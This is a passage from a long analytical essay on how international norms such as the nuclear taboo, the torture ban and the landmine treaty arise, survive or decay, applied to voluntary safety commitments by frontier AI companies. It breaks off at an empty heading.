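Germany's submarine force had prepared to attack merchant shipping. Hitler at first told it to observe the rules, partly to avoid provoking neutral countries, but his naval commanders pressed him to relax them. The Royal Navy still believed in battleships and considered submarines secondary. In the air, by contrast, British officers had taught for years that bombing could win a war by breaking the enemy's morale, while the German air force had prepared mainly to support the army. Britain sent bombers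 against industry in the Ruhr in May 1940, months before Germany's main campaign against British cities.

Neither the British nor the German army considered gas very useful, because it drifts with the wind and slows an advance. When the head of the British army proposed gassing German troops if they landed in 1940, a senior officer objected that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill still had aircraft prepared for it. In 1944 he asked for a study of gas attacks on Germany and dismissed the moral objections as absurd, but his military planners advised against it, largely because they doubted that gas would help.

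Factors other than culture could explain much of this. Both sides could retaliate with gas, and Germany held back its new nerve agents partly because Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Germany's surface fleet was weak, so its navy had good reason to favour submarines. But it began the war with only 57 of them, fewer than half of which could operate in the Atlantic, and a government acting purely on calculation might have waited until it had enough to make breaking the norm worthwhile.

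The American navy doesn't fit Legro's explanation well. Its submariners had trained mainly to scout for the battle fleet and attack warships, and its instructions told them to respect the law. Yet within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Culture may matter most while leaders are still deciding how far to go, but three norms and a few armed services are too few to support a firmer conclusion. The comparison is stronger evidence that an AI norm shouldn't be judged by how well its text is written and how many governments have endorsed it, because the submarine rule did well on both.

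### How the American air force adopted a norm

If culture matters this much, a campaigner needs to know how a norm becomes part of it. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *‘The most humane of all weapons’*, argue that the American air force first committed itself to precision bombing, and that this commitment then strengthened the norm of discrimination, which forbids deliberately attacking civilians. They reject the usual account, in which the public and political leaders gradually insisted on sparing civilians and the air force responded by becoming more precise.

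The study covered 79 articles from the New York Times and international law journals, published between 1922 and 1935. From 1925 on, moral arguments about air power were split almost equally between two positions. One was that bombing civilians was wrong. Many army and navy officers took this position, which suited their aim of keeping the air force subordinate. The other was that terrorising civilians was humane because it would end wars quickly or prevent them. Its best-known advocate was Billy Mitchell, the senior American air commander of the First World War.

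The argument was settled partly by new equipment. By the mid-1930s the air force had the long-range B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which the navy had first wanted for attacking ships. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama could now plan to cripple an enemy by bombing its power stations, railways and factories. This doctrine offered them a way to gain independence, and they defended it with their opponents' moral language. Some were sincere, but in 1934 one instructor, Major Harold George, told a government commission that industry was a better target than civilians because bombing it was more effective, not because of any "precept of humanity".

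The borrowed language still had effects. Arguments for terror bombing almost disappeared from the American press. During the war, American commanders objected in private to joining Britain's attacks on German cities. General Ira Eaker wrote that history should never convict them of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street". American bombers also kept flying by day, which let crews see their targets but exposed them to German fighters. In one raid on Schweinfurt, the Germans shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers, and 593 airmen were lost.

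Goddard and Larkin treat these losses as evidence that the norm mattered. I am more cautious because the air force also believed that precision was the best way to win, so for most of the war it did not have to choose between the norm and its interests. The letters are better evidence. Commanders feared that the service would get a bad name, even though the public showed little sign of minding. Their fear was self-interested, but it makes sense only if they expected other people to hold the norm.

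The norm also changed as the air force adopted it. The test shifted from whether civilians had died to whether the crews had aimed at a military target. In 1941 an air commander calculated that it would take more than 120 bombers and over 1,000 bombs to score the nine hits needed to destroy a set of canal locks. The new standard counted this as precise bombing, even though more than 99 per cent of the bombs would have missed. In March 1945 American bombers killed over 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night, and their commanders still described the aim as destroying industrial and strategic targets.

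### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The non-use of nuclear weapons, the longest-lasting restraint in modern war, may be the best evidence against the sceptics. Nina Tannenwald argues, in a 1999 article and her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), that leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and that fear of retaliation doesn't explain why the United States refrained from using them against enemies who had none. According to the summary of this argument in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), some leaders came to find nuclear use unthinkable, while others feared that the public would condemn it.

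Korea is her most important early case. On 30 November 1950, as Chinese troops drove American forces back, President Truman told reporters that the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide on its use. The second part was untrue, but *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010) recounts that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to implore Truman not to use the bomb. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

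That remark is hard for a sceptic to dismiss. Neither man shared the taboo, both saw it as an obstacle to something they wanted to be able to do, and they had no audience to impress. The remark is the reverse of Clinton's excuse about landmines in Korea, and stronger evidence, because people have little reason to complain privately about a constraint that doesn't exist.

The restraint in Korea has other possible explanations, though. In 1950 the United States had only a few hundred bombs, which it might need against the Soviet Union, and Korea had few targets worth using one on. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that leaders held back largely because using the bomb would damage their country's reputation and make it easier for others to use theirs. He calls this restraint a tradition because it rests more on prudence than on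 moral horror.

The later cases are mixed too. In April 1972 President Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb in Vietnam, and Kissinger replied that this would be "too much". Nixon plainly didn't find using the bomb unthinkable, but he didn't use it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. Iraq could not have retaliated in kind. But the United States expected to win without nuclear weapons, and General Colin Powell concluded that they were impractical after his staff studied their use against Iraqi troops.

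None of these cases separates the effect of the taboo from that of prudence. Using nuclear weapons in Korea could have gained a lot but was also very risky, and in Iraq there was little to gain even though the risk was low. Precedent is also less of a rival explanation than it seems, because it depends on the shared distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons that Schelling described, which is much of what Tannenwald means by a taboo.

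### Asking the public

Polls that once seemed to support the idea of a taboo on using nuclear weapons never made people weigh Japanese lives against American ones. In those polls, Americans' support for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

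In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to react to a fictional news story in which Al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear weapons, and both options would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of working, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 45 per cent, about 51 per cent did. The researchers concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cared mostly about what worked.

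The first result suggests some aversion, since about four in five people chose conventional weapons when the choice made no difference to the outcome. But a taboo should not disappear for half the public when conventional weapons become less reliable.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then recreated the choice of 1945 for a representative sample of Americans, surveyed in July 2015. As Stanford News (2017) describes the scenario, Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, in an invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another.

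About 60 per cent of survey respondents approved of a hypothetical US strike on Iran that killed 100,000 civilians, and almost as many approved when it killed two million, Sagan told an audience at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). The first strike would kill five Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved, and the second would kill a hundred. When respondents had to choose for themselves, the strike killing two million was the only one they rated below a ground invasion, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. But approval may matter more to a president worried about blame, and a majority would have supported a president who ordered even that strike.

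The results of later studies are more complicated. According to Goddard and Larkin's review, Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, where people preferred conventional weapons if everything else was equal and supported nuclear strikes less as civilian deaths rose. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the American experiments with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained opinion. Respondents who learned about the disadvantages of nuclear use also supported it less.

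The most recent results are less encouraging. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of them as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. The paper attributes support for strikes partly to psychic numbing, in which people respond less and less to each additional death. That might help explain why approval hardly changed between 100,000 deaths and two million.

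### Whether public opinion is the right place to look

Defenders of the taboo reply that ordinary citizens don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They say the taboo operates among the leaders, officials and diplomats who would have to propose a nuclear strike, approve it or explain it to allies. A survey also leaves out most of what would happen in a real crisis. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff took no position in the Iran story, whereas foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that fictional scenarios lack real political stakes.

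Reid Pauly later studied the records of wargames in which American officials and officers acted out Cold War crises. Goddard and Larkin report that these players worried about retaliation but also about getting a reputation as warmongers. Wargames are as hypothetical as surveys, but these provide some evidence about the kind of people who would make the decision.

The reply only partly succeeds, because in Tannenwald's own account presidents held back partly because they feared public opinion. If the surveys are right, some of that fear was misplaced. It could still have restrained them, but such restraint is fragile, because a president who read the surveys might decide that a strike would do him less political harm than his predecessors had assumed.

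Foreign opinion may not be a dependable constraint either. NSC 68, an American policy paper from 1950, predicted that many people abroad would doubt the justice of an American nuclear war. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, tested a related idea. Support for a nuclear strike ranged from 37 to 54 per cent, and it was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the strike than when the respondent's own government did. However, both countries have nuclear weapons, and none of the imaginary targets did. Attlee's flight to Washington suggests that allied governments may object more than their voters would.

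### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created conditions that could test the norm against using nuclear weapons. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and by that autumn Russia was losing ground around Kharkiv and Kherson. Vladimir Putin had already made nuclear threats to discourage Western countries from helping Ukraine. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent.

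Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon, and governments it needed made their disapproval clear. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons that November, and the G20, to which Russia belongs, declared both "inadmissible". But Russia had other reasons to hold back. The United States had warned privately of catastrophic consequences, and a nuclear weapon would have done limited damage to troops spread along a front hundreds of miles long. Nobody will know how much each reason counted until historians can read what Putin and his generals said to each other.

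Russia's nuclear threats are easier to judge. Russia kept making them despite the disapproval, and they probably made Western governments slower to send some weapons. The norm against using nuclear weapons therefore looks much stronger than any norm against threatening to use them. A sceptic would predict roughly this, because making a threat has few drawbacks and can bring real benefits.

Small, accurate nuclear weapons may also test the taboo. Goddard and Larkin explain that their expected effect depends on which account of restraint is right. If leaders hold back because nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, a weapon that killed mainly soldiers would weaken the objection. If they regard every nuclear weapon as illegitimate, its size shouldn't matter. Some American writers already defend small nuclear weapons as more ethical than large ones. The air force made much the same argument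 for precision bombing in the 1930s.

### Inside the organisations that would have to obey

Nuclear history also complicates Legro's argument. In the 1950s the American army and air force reorganised themselves around nuclear weapons, and in May 1953 the Joint Chiefs recommended plans for using them if the war in Korea had to be widened. If military culture alone had determined the outcome, the United States might well have used them. But presidents had kept the decision for themselves, so the norm against using nuclear weapons could survive even though it had little influence on the generals. In 1948 Truman had refused to let the armed forces take custody of the bombs from a civilian agency, arguing that they were not ordinary weapons.

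A proposed norm therefore has to take hold among the people who would actually decide whether to break it. It is easier to check whether a particular group has internalised a norm than whether a whole state or company has. One can ask what the group's members train for, what it spends money on, whom it promotes, and whether its planners prepare the forbidden option. Asking those questions about the German submarine force in 1938 would have revealed more than reading the protocol.

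Suppose an AI company promises to limit recursive self-improvement, but its research managers have targets for automating their own work, and all its plans for the next year assume they will meet those targets. When the limit becomes expensive, the staff who know most about the decision will have strong reasons to argue for relaxing it, as Hitler's naval commanders did. The promise would be more believable if the company had planned, budgeted and hired for slower progress.

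The air force's experience suggests that one way to get an organisation to accept a norm is to offer it a means of complying that also serves its ambitions. Better methods for understanding and controlling models could do this for AI companies if they also made the models easier to sell. But a company may then redefine the norm to suit the method. "Keep AI under human control" could come to mean "run the approved tests before release", and a company could pass every test and still lose control of its model. Whoever drafts the norm should say what outcome it is meant to prevent, and should let someone outside the company judge whether that outcome has occurred.

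## How norms survive challenge, and how they decay

In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined the country's harbours. It called this collective self-defence, which the UN Charter allows. The International Court of Justice rejected that defence in 1986, but the judges wrote that when a government breaks a rule and then appeals to an exception within the same rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule".

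An excuse has this effect because it concedes that the rule applies. But somebody has to demand the excuse and be willing to reject a bad one. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin also claimed self-defence, but 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion, with five against. The vote did not get Russian troops out of Ukraine, but it showed that most governments still considered the invasion a violation, even though states have often broken the ban on using force, sometimes blatantly (Lesch and Marxsen 2023).

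Condemning breaches protects a norm only up to a point. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things we lost in the fire* that a norm is stable while compliance is fairly high and the actors it binds still describe a breach as a breach. If breaches become constant, those actors stop trusting each other to comply. In Bicchieri's terms, condemnation protects the normative expectation, but the empirical expectation depends on what others do.

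### Two kinds of dispute

Governments argue about norms in two main ways. In *application contestation*, they accept a norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case, or what it requires there. In *validity contestation*, they question whether the norm should bind anyone. For example, a government that denies that its interrogators' methods amount to torture is disputing application, while one that defends torture in an emergency is disputing validity, because the ban allows no exceptions.

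Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect application disputes to leave a norm intact and often to make it clearer, since nobody can foresee every case when drafting a rule. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the military government refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to deliver aid anyway under the responsibility to protect. Other governments disagreed, and the argument clarified that the norm doesn't cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm to its people. Validity disputes are more dangerous because a government that rejects a norm has no reason to treat a breach as wrong.

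Some scholars doubt that outright rejection does a norm much harm. The academic blog post *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, from Duck of Minerva, argues that governments almost always explain why they reject a norm, which helps to settle what the norm means. That may be true, but clarifying a norm doesn't ensure that any government will follow it.

### Six disputes compared

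*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the distinction on four modern norms: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the duty to prosecute people for the worst international crimes, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. It also tested it on two historical cases, the Atlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels.

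For the modern cases, the team read newspapers, diplomatic records and debates in international organisations, and sorted the challenges into the two kinds. It judged robustness by whether governments still accepted the norm in words, how they reacted when others broke it, whether they complied, and whether they had built it into their own laws and procedures. The measures of challenge and robustness overlap a little, because a government that rejects a norm's core claim also lowers the recorded level of acceptance, so the finding would be partly circular if it rested only on what governments said.

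Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only their application, provided the dispute didn't become permanent. Robust norms aren't necessarily good, as the historical cases show. The chapter titles of *International Norm Disputes* describe privateering norms as surprisingly robust and the slave trade as a case of "stabilization through contestation".

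The ban on torture survived a challenge from the most powerful state in the world. Between 2002 and 2008, the CIA held 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding, on 39 of them. President George W. Bush insisted that the United States did not torture. But *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) shows that his lawyers argued in memos that pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death, and also that the president's wartime powers put him beyond the reach of international law. The first argument looks like application contestation because it disputes only the definition of torture, but the second would have let a president order torture.

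In 2006 an American delegation answered questions in Geneva from the Committee against Torture, the independent experts who review every party to the UN convention against torture. The committee rejected the American arguments and asked the United States to abandon methods such as waterboarding. It later published a general comment confirming that the ban on torture has no exceptions. American officials disputed the committee's authority, but the United States stayed in the convention. By 2008 the American challenge to the ban had almost disappeared, and few other governments had copied it. President Obama later withdrew the legal memos that had defended the methods.

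The committee deserves only part of the credit. The US Supreme Court also ruled in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions protected these detainees, American allies refused to support the memos, and some intelligence officials doubted that the methods worked. No senior official went on trial, so the outcome also shows that a norm can be confirmed without much enforcement.

By contrast, disputes over whaling narrowed to how a ban applied. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, after environmental groups encouraged non-whaling countries to join and help reach the required three-quarters majority. The United States threatened sanctions against countries that kept hunting, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. The remaining disputes were over questions such as whether Japan's hunts were really scientific research, which the moratorium allowed.

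During the 1990s, whaling countries began to attack the ban itself. Its supporters had justified it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left. But when some populations turned out not to be endangered, anti-whaling states blocked or delayed proposals to allow hunting them. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Japan copied its opponents by recruiting small states to the commission, which in 2006 passed its first pro-whaling resolution since the moratorium. Whaling became a matter of principle in countries where it was no longer a significant part of the economy. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think the sanctions and aggressive campaigning that had helped establish the norm now provoked a backlash.

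As of 2013, violations of the moratorium on commercial whaling had reportedly not risen dramatically. A year later the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt was not for scientific purposes, and in 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters. The moratorium lost an important participant, but whales in the Southern Ocean became safer.

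### Whether challengers got a fair hearing

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the shift to validity contestation in the modern cases depended on whether challengers thought international institutions were treating them fairly. Their best evidence is the contrast between the torture committee and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which African governments had helped to create.

In 2005 the UN Security Council referred the conflict in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, although Sudan and three of the council's permanent members did not belong to the court. The prosecutor then sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the council to suspend the case for the sake of peace talks, as the court's statute allows, but the council only took note of the request. Kenya, whose future president and deputy president were also under investigation, got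 an informal dialogue but no suspension. African governments then proposed letting the General Assembly grant suspensions, but failed to win a majority.

Their complaints grew more radical after that. The African Union told its members not to help arrest al-Bashir, who made more than 75 trips abroad after his indictment. It later called on them to leave the court, but only Burundi did, in 2017. South Africa and The Gambia gave notice that they would leave, then withdrew it. Lesch and colleagues conclude that an unresponsive hierarchy turned a dispute over particular cases into one over the court's right to prosecute Africans at all.

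The comparison has a weakness because the ICC could put a president in prison, while the torture committee could only make recommendations. Al-Bashir would have resisted arrest no matter how politely the Security Council had answered. Lesch and colleagues reply that self-interest explains Sudan and Kenya but not the many African governments whose leaders were not under investigation. That is a reasonable answer, although some of those leaders may have worried about being next. Lesch and colleagues also say that their argument needs further testing.

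### Whether norms ever die

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that unpunished violations encourage more violations. A norm has disappeared once people no longer call the behavior it prohibited a violation. Their examples include the norm against hiring mercenaries and the rule on submarine attacks that collapsed in the Second World War.

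Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that these norms are still alive. They think scholars judge norms too much by compliance, which rises and falls, and treat each norm in isolation. Most norms belong to a larger structure of rules that helps them recover. Norms that seem to have died have usually been modified, been replaced by another norm, or become obsolete. For instance, governments hardly ever declare war now, but the 1949 Geneva Conventions apply to armed conflicts whether or not anyone has declared them, so a declaration protects fewer people than it once did.

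The submarine rule partly supports each side. At Nuremberg in 1946, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the 1936 protocol, but they did not base his sentence on these breaches because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way. The judges still called the sinkings violations, so the norm had not disappeared by Panke and Petersohn's own test, even though it had done almost nothing for the sailors it was meant to protect.

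Percy and Sandholtz are probably right that norms seldom vanish completely, but they consider a norm dead only if it ceases to exist in any form, which makes it easy for a norm to count as surviving. Anyone relying on a norm for protection needs to know whether it will restrain others this year, and a rule that returns in modified form two decades later is little help.

### Four ways a dispute can end

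Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, gives a more detailed way to describe the outcome of a dispute. She divides each side's argument into a *frame* (the norm that side invokes) and a *claim* (the action that side says should follow). A dispute may end with governments agreeing on both, on one or on neither.

| | They agree on the norm | They disagree on the norm |
|---|---|---|
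| **They agree on the action** | Clarification | Neglect |
| **They disagree on the action** | Recognition | Impasse |

The dispute over torture ended in clarification, because the United States largely gave up its interpretation. The argument before the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of recognition. Security Council members all accepted that Resolution 1441 applied but disagreed about whether it allowed more than inspections and diplomacy. Libya in 2011 is an example of neglect, because the council authorised a no-fly zone although its members disagreed about which norm justified it. The dispute over Kosovo's independence remains at an impasse. The United States called Kosovo a unique case, Russia insisted on Serbia's territorial integrity, and they still disagree about whether Kosovo is a state.

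Stimmer argues that an outcome is more stable when governments agree on the norm than when they agree on the action, because agreeing on the norm creates an expectation that they will apply it consistently. The Libyan case fits this argument. The council's members had agreed on what to do that one time, which gave them little basis for agreeing on Syria later.

Clarifying a norm can also weaken the protection it provides. Before 2001, many governments rejected American claims that a state could use force in self-defence against a country that harboured terrorists. After the September 11 attacks, most of them accepted the claim, at least tacitly, in the case of Afghanistan. This made the right to self-defence clearer but narrowed the ban on using force.

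### Why measures of robustness disagree

*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) explains that scholars measure a norm's robustness by its legal character, how widely states accept it, and how far states comply with it and implement it. Scholars often combine these measures and have reached competing conclusions.

The responsibility to protect shows how much measures of a norm's strength can differ. Governments accepted it unanimously at a UN summit in 2005. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann judged in 2013 that the arguments over Libya and Syria were about how to apply the norm and could even strengthen it. *Is the R2P Failing?* (2019) makes a similar case. Most governments still accept the norm in words. When the General Assembly voted in 2021 to discuss it every year, 115 states were in favour and 15 against. But the Security Council never authorised force to protect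 Syrian civilians, and a researcher who counted lives saved would judge the norm much less successful. Acceptance in words is weak evidence of a norm's strength when the norm requires other countries to do something dangerous and expensive.

Researchers also have to decide what silence means. Stimmer treats it as indecision early in a dispute and as tacit approval once one interpretation is becoming dominant. A more sceptical researcher might treat it as indifference throughout, and therefore judge norms to be weaker.

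Studying public disputes can miss changes in norms. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence argue in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* that norms and everyday practice can diverge without anyone intending it. For example, outside observers see large changes in when UN peacekeepers may use force, while the people involved often describe continuity. A norm could decay this way without any government speaking against it.

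### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

No state had left the Ottawa Convention on landmines before 2025. Five NATO members then left within two months of each other. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the state gives notice.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
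| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat had grown significantly and that their armed forces needed flexibility and freedom of choice. They promised to stay committed to the laws of war, including the protection of civilians. Finland's government gave similar reasons.

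Ukraine, a party since 2006, had a harder legal problem because a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty, and several other parties objected that the treaty has no provision for suspension.

Other governments expressed regret about the withdrawals but did not punish the five states that left. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and warned that weaker commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines. The UN Secretary-General said he was gravely concerned. But the five states remained trusted allies of many of the countries that criticised them. By Jurkovich's test of how others react to a breach, the norm was visible but weak. Leaving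 with proper notice is also lawful, so critics could call the withdrawals regrettable but not illegal.

The governments that left said that their own situation was exceptional, much as Clinton had said about Korea, not that mines were acceptable everywhere. Under Zimmermann and colleagues' approach, demands to exempt certain states or to put national security first count as validity contestation. That seems a better reading here than a dispute about application, although the governments' argument resembles one. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", and its drafters knew that countries get invaded, so a ban that lapses when an army most wants the weapon is a different norm from the one these countries joined.

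The challenge is limited, though, because the governments rejected the absolute ban but kept the principle that armies must protect civilians from mines. They also reopened the factual question of whether mines are militarily useful. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by military experts who concluded that mines had little military value, which made a ban easier to accept. Many officers who have watched the war in Ukraine now disagree with that conclusion.

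The number of departures is a misleading measure of the norm's strength. The five states that left were only 3 per cent of the treaty's 166 parties in mid-2025, but they were five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia. Most of the remaining parties have no powerful neighbour threatening them, so their membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one.

When they joined, all five countries expected little danger from being without mines. The Baltic states joined mostly because it required little sacrifice, since they had small stockpiles and were entering NATO around that time, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. Finland and Poland made a real sacrifice, each destroying about a million mines. In the terms of the stag hunt, S, the payoff from showing restraint alone, fell sharply for all five once they saw a neighbour that had not joined the treaty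 invade another country. S probably fell less for Norway, whose border with Russia is short and remote. Norway had also hosted the negotiations in 1997 and had more of its reputation invested in the result.

Governments could likewise sign an AI norm while they have no frontier developer to restrain, then ask for an exemption when they acquire one or when a rival outside the agreement pulls ahead. An agreement would be more secure if its drafters decided beforehand what members may do when a non-member threatens them. Under the landmine treaty, members could only comply fully or leave.

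### What lasting norms have in common

Legal form protects norms less than one might expect. Lesch and colleagues classify both the torture ban and the duty to prosecute as precise, binding and strongly institutionalised, but only the torture ban survived its challenge intact. Legro found much the same with the submarine rule. But a treaty makes breaches easier to identify and gives critics a stronger basis for objecting, as Ukraine's attempted suspension shows. Having the same norm in several bodies of law may also help. Torture is illegal under human rights law, the laws of war and international criminal law, so the Bush administration's lawyers had to argue around all three.

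There is better evidence that norms last longer when they are interpreted by a body that challengers regard as fair. The torture ban had such a body, African governments didn't think the ICC and the Security Council were listening to them, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann observed that the whaling moratorium had no such body. But these are only three cases, studied largely by the same group of researchers, and none of them isolates the effect of fairness. Whaling also later provided some evidence against the idea, since Japan left the commission after a respected court had heard its case and ruled against it. The landmine withdrawals suggest a further limit. The departing governments were afraid of Russia, which a fairer body would not have changed, and none of them complained mainly about unfair procedures.

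The evidence on challengers' power is the most mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that relative power mattered in their two historical cases, but in the modern ones the United States failed to change the torture ban, while much weaker African states damaged the duty to prosecute. The number of governments that join a challenge, and how much the norm depends on them, may matter more than how powerful any one of them is. The United States was nearly alone in defending its interrogation methods, whereas African states were the largest regional group in the ICC. When the United States did change a norm, by widening the right to self-defence after 2001, most other governments supported it.

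## How norms work among AI companies

Most norms that scholars have studied bind governments, but a norm on frontier AI would also have to hold among a handful of companies. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that these companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

Governments also tend to copy rules that companies already follow, because a working practice is easier to write into law than an untried one. In 2009 five companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and the American government issued similar guidance a year later. Both were voluntary, so a company could save money by skipping the checks. By September 2026 California's legislature had passed AB 1864, a bill that would make screening compulsory. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global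 affairs, announced the company's support for the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

### How companies differ from states

A norm among five or six developers is easier to monitor than one among 193 states, because the companies follow each other closely and their researchers know one another. But nearly every company is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, so campaigners can't build momentum by recruiting the easiest companies first.

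Companies also answer to investors, and they depend on staff who can leave. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale, threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff.

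Staff can also leave in protest. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Outsiders can learn something about a company from departures like his that they can't learn from its published policies, but these departures also leave fewer people inside to object the next time.

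Companies that agree to limit production may be running an illegal cartel, even though governments can limit an activity by treaty. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. AI developers can probably agree on testing methods without much legal risk, but a joint pause in training might need a government's permission.

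Governments can also override companies, either by enforcing their restraint or by pressing them to give it up. Chesterman cites American controls on chip exports. He also describes the American defence department's public dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, after the company's chief executive asked the department not to use the Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

### Promises and scores

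Seven American companies made the first important set of commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the files that contain a trained model (its "weights") and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept these commitments. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11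 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Apple also had only five months to comply. The scores do not show whether the promises changed what companies did, a doubt that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about treaties. But rivals have to judge each other largely on public evidence, and an average score of 53 per cent gives them little reason for confidence.

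Disclosure doesn't prove that a safeguard works, either. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it was protecting its training environments with strict access controls and penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach came to light seventeen months later.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks from its models would be intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the intolerable level.

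The deadline seems to have led companies to publish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these policies and found them at twelve companies. According to its dates, seven of the twelve published their first policy between 3 and 17 February 2025. But four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, bringing the total to twenty, and eight of those twenty are missing from the collection, including all three Chinese companies.

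The policies themselves were weak. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and five colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best part of every rival's policy would have scored 52 per cent. Several companies have since revised their policies, so the scores are partly out of date.

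### How the policies changed

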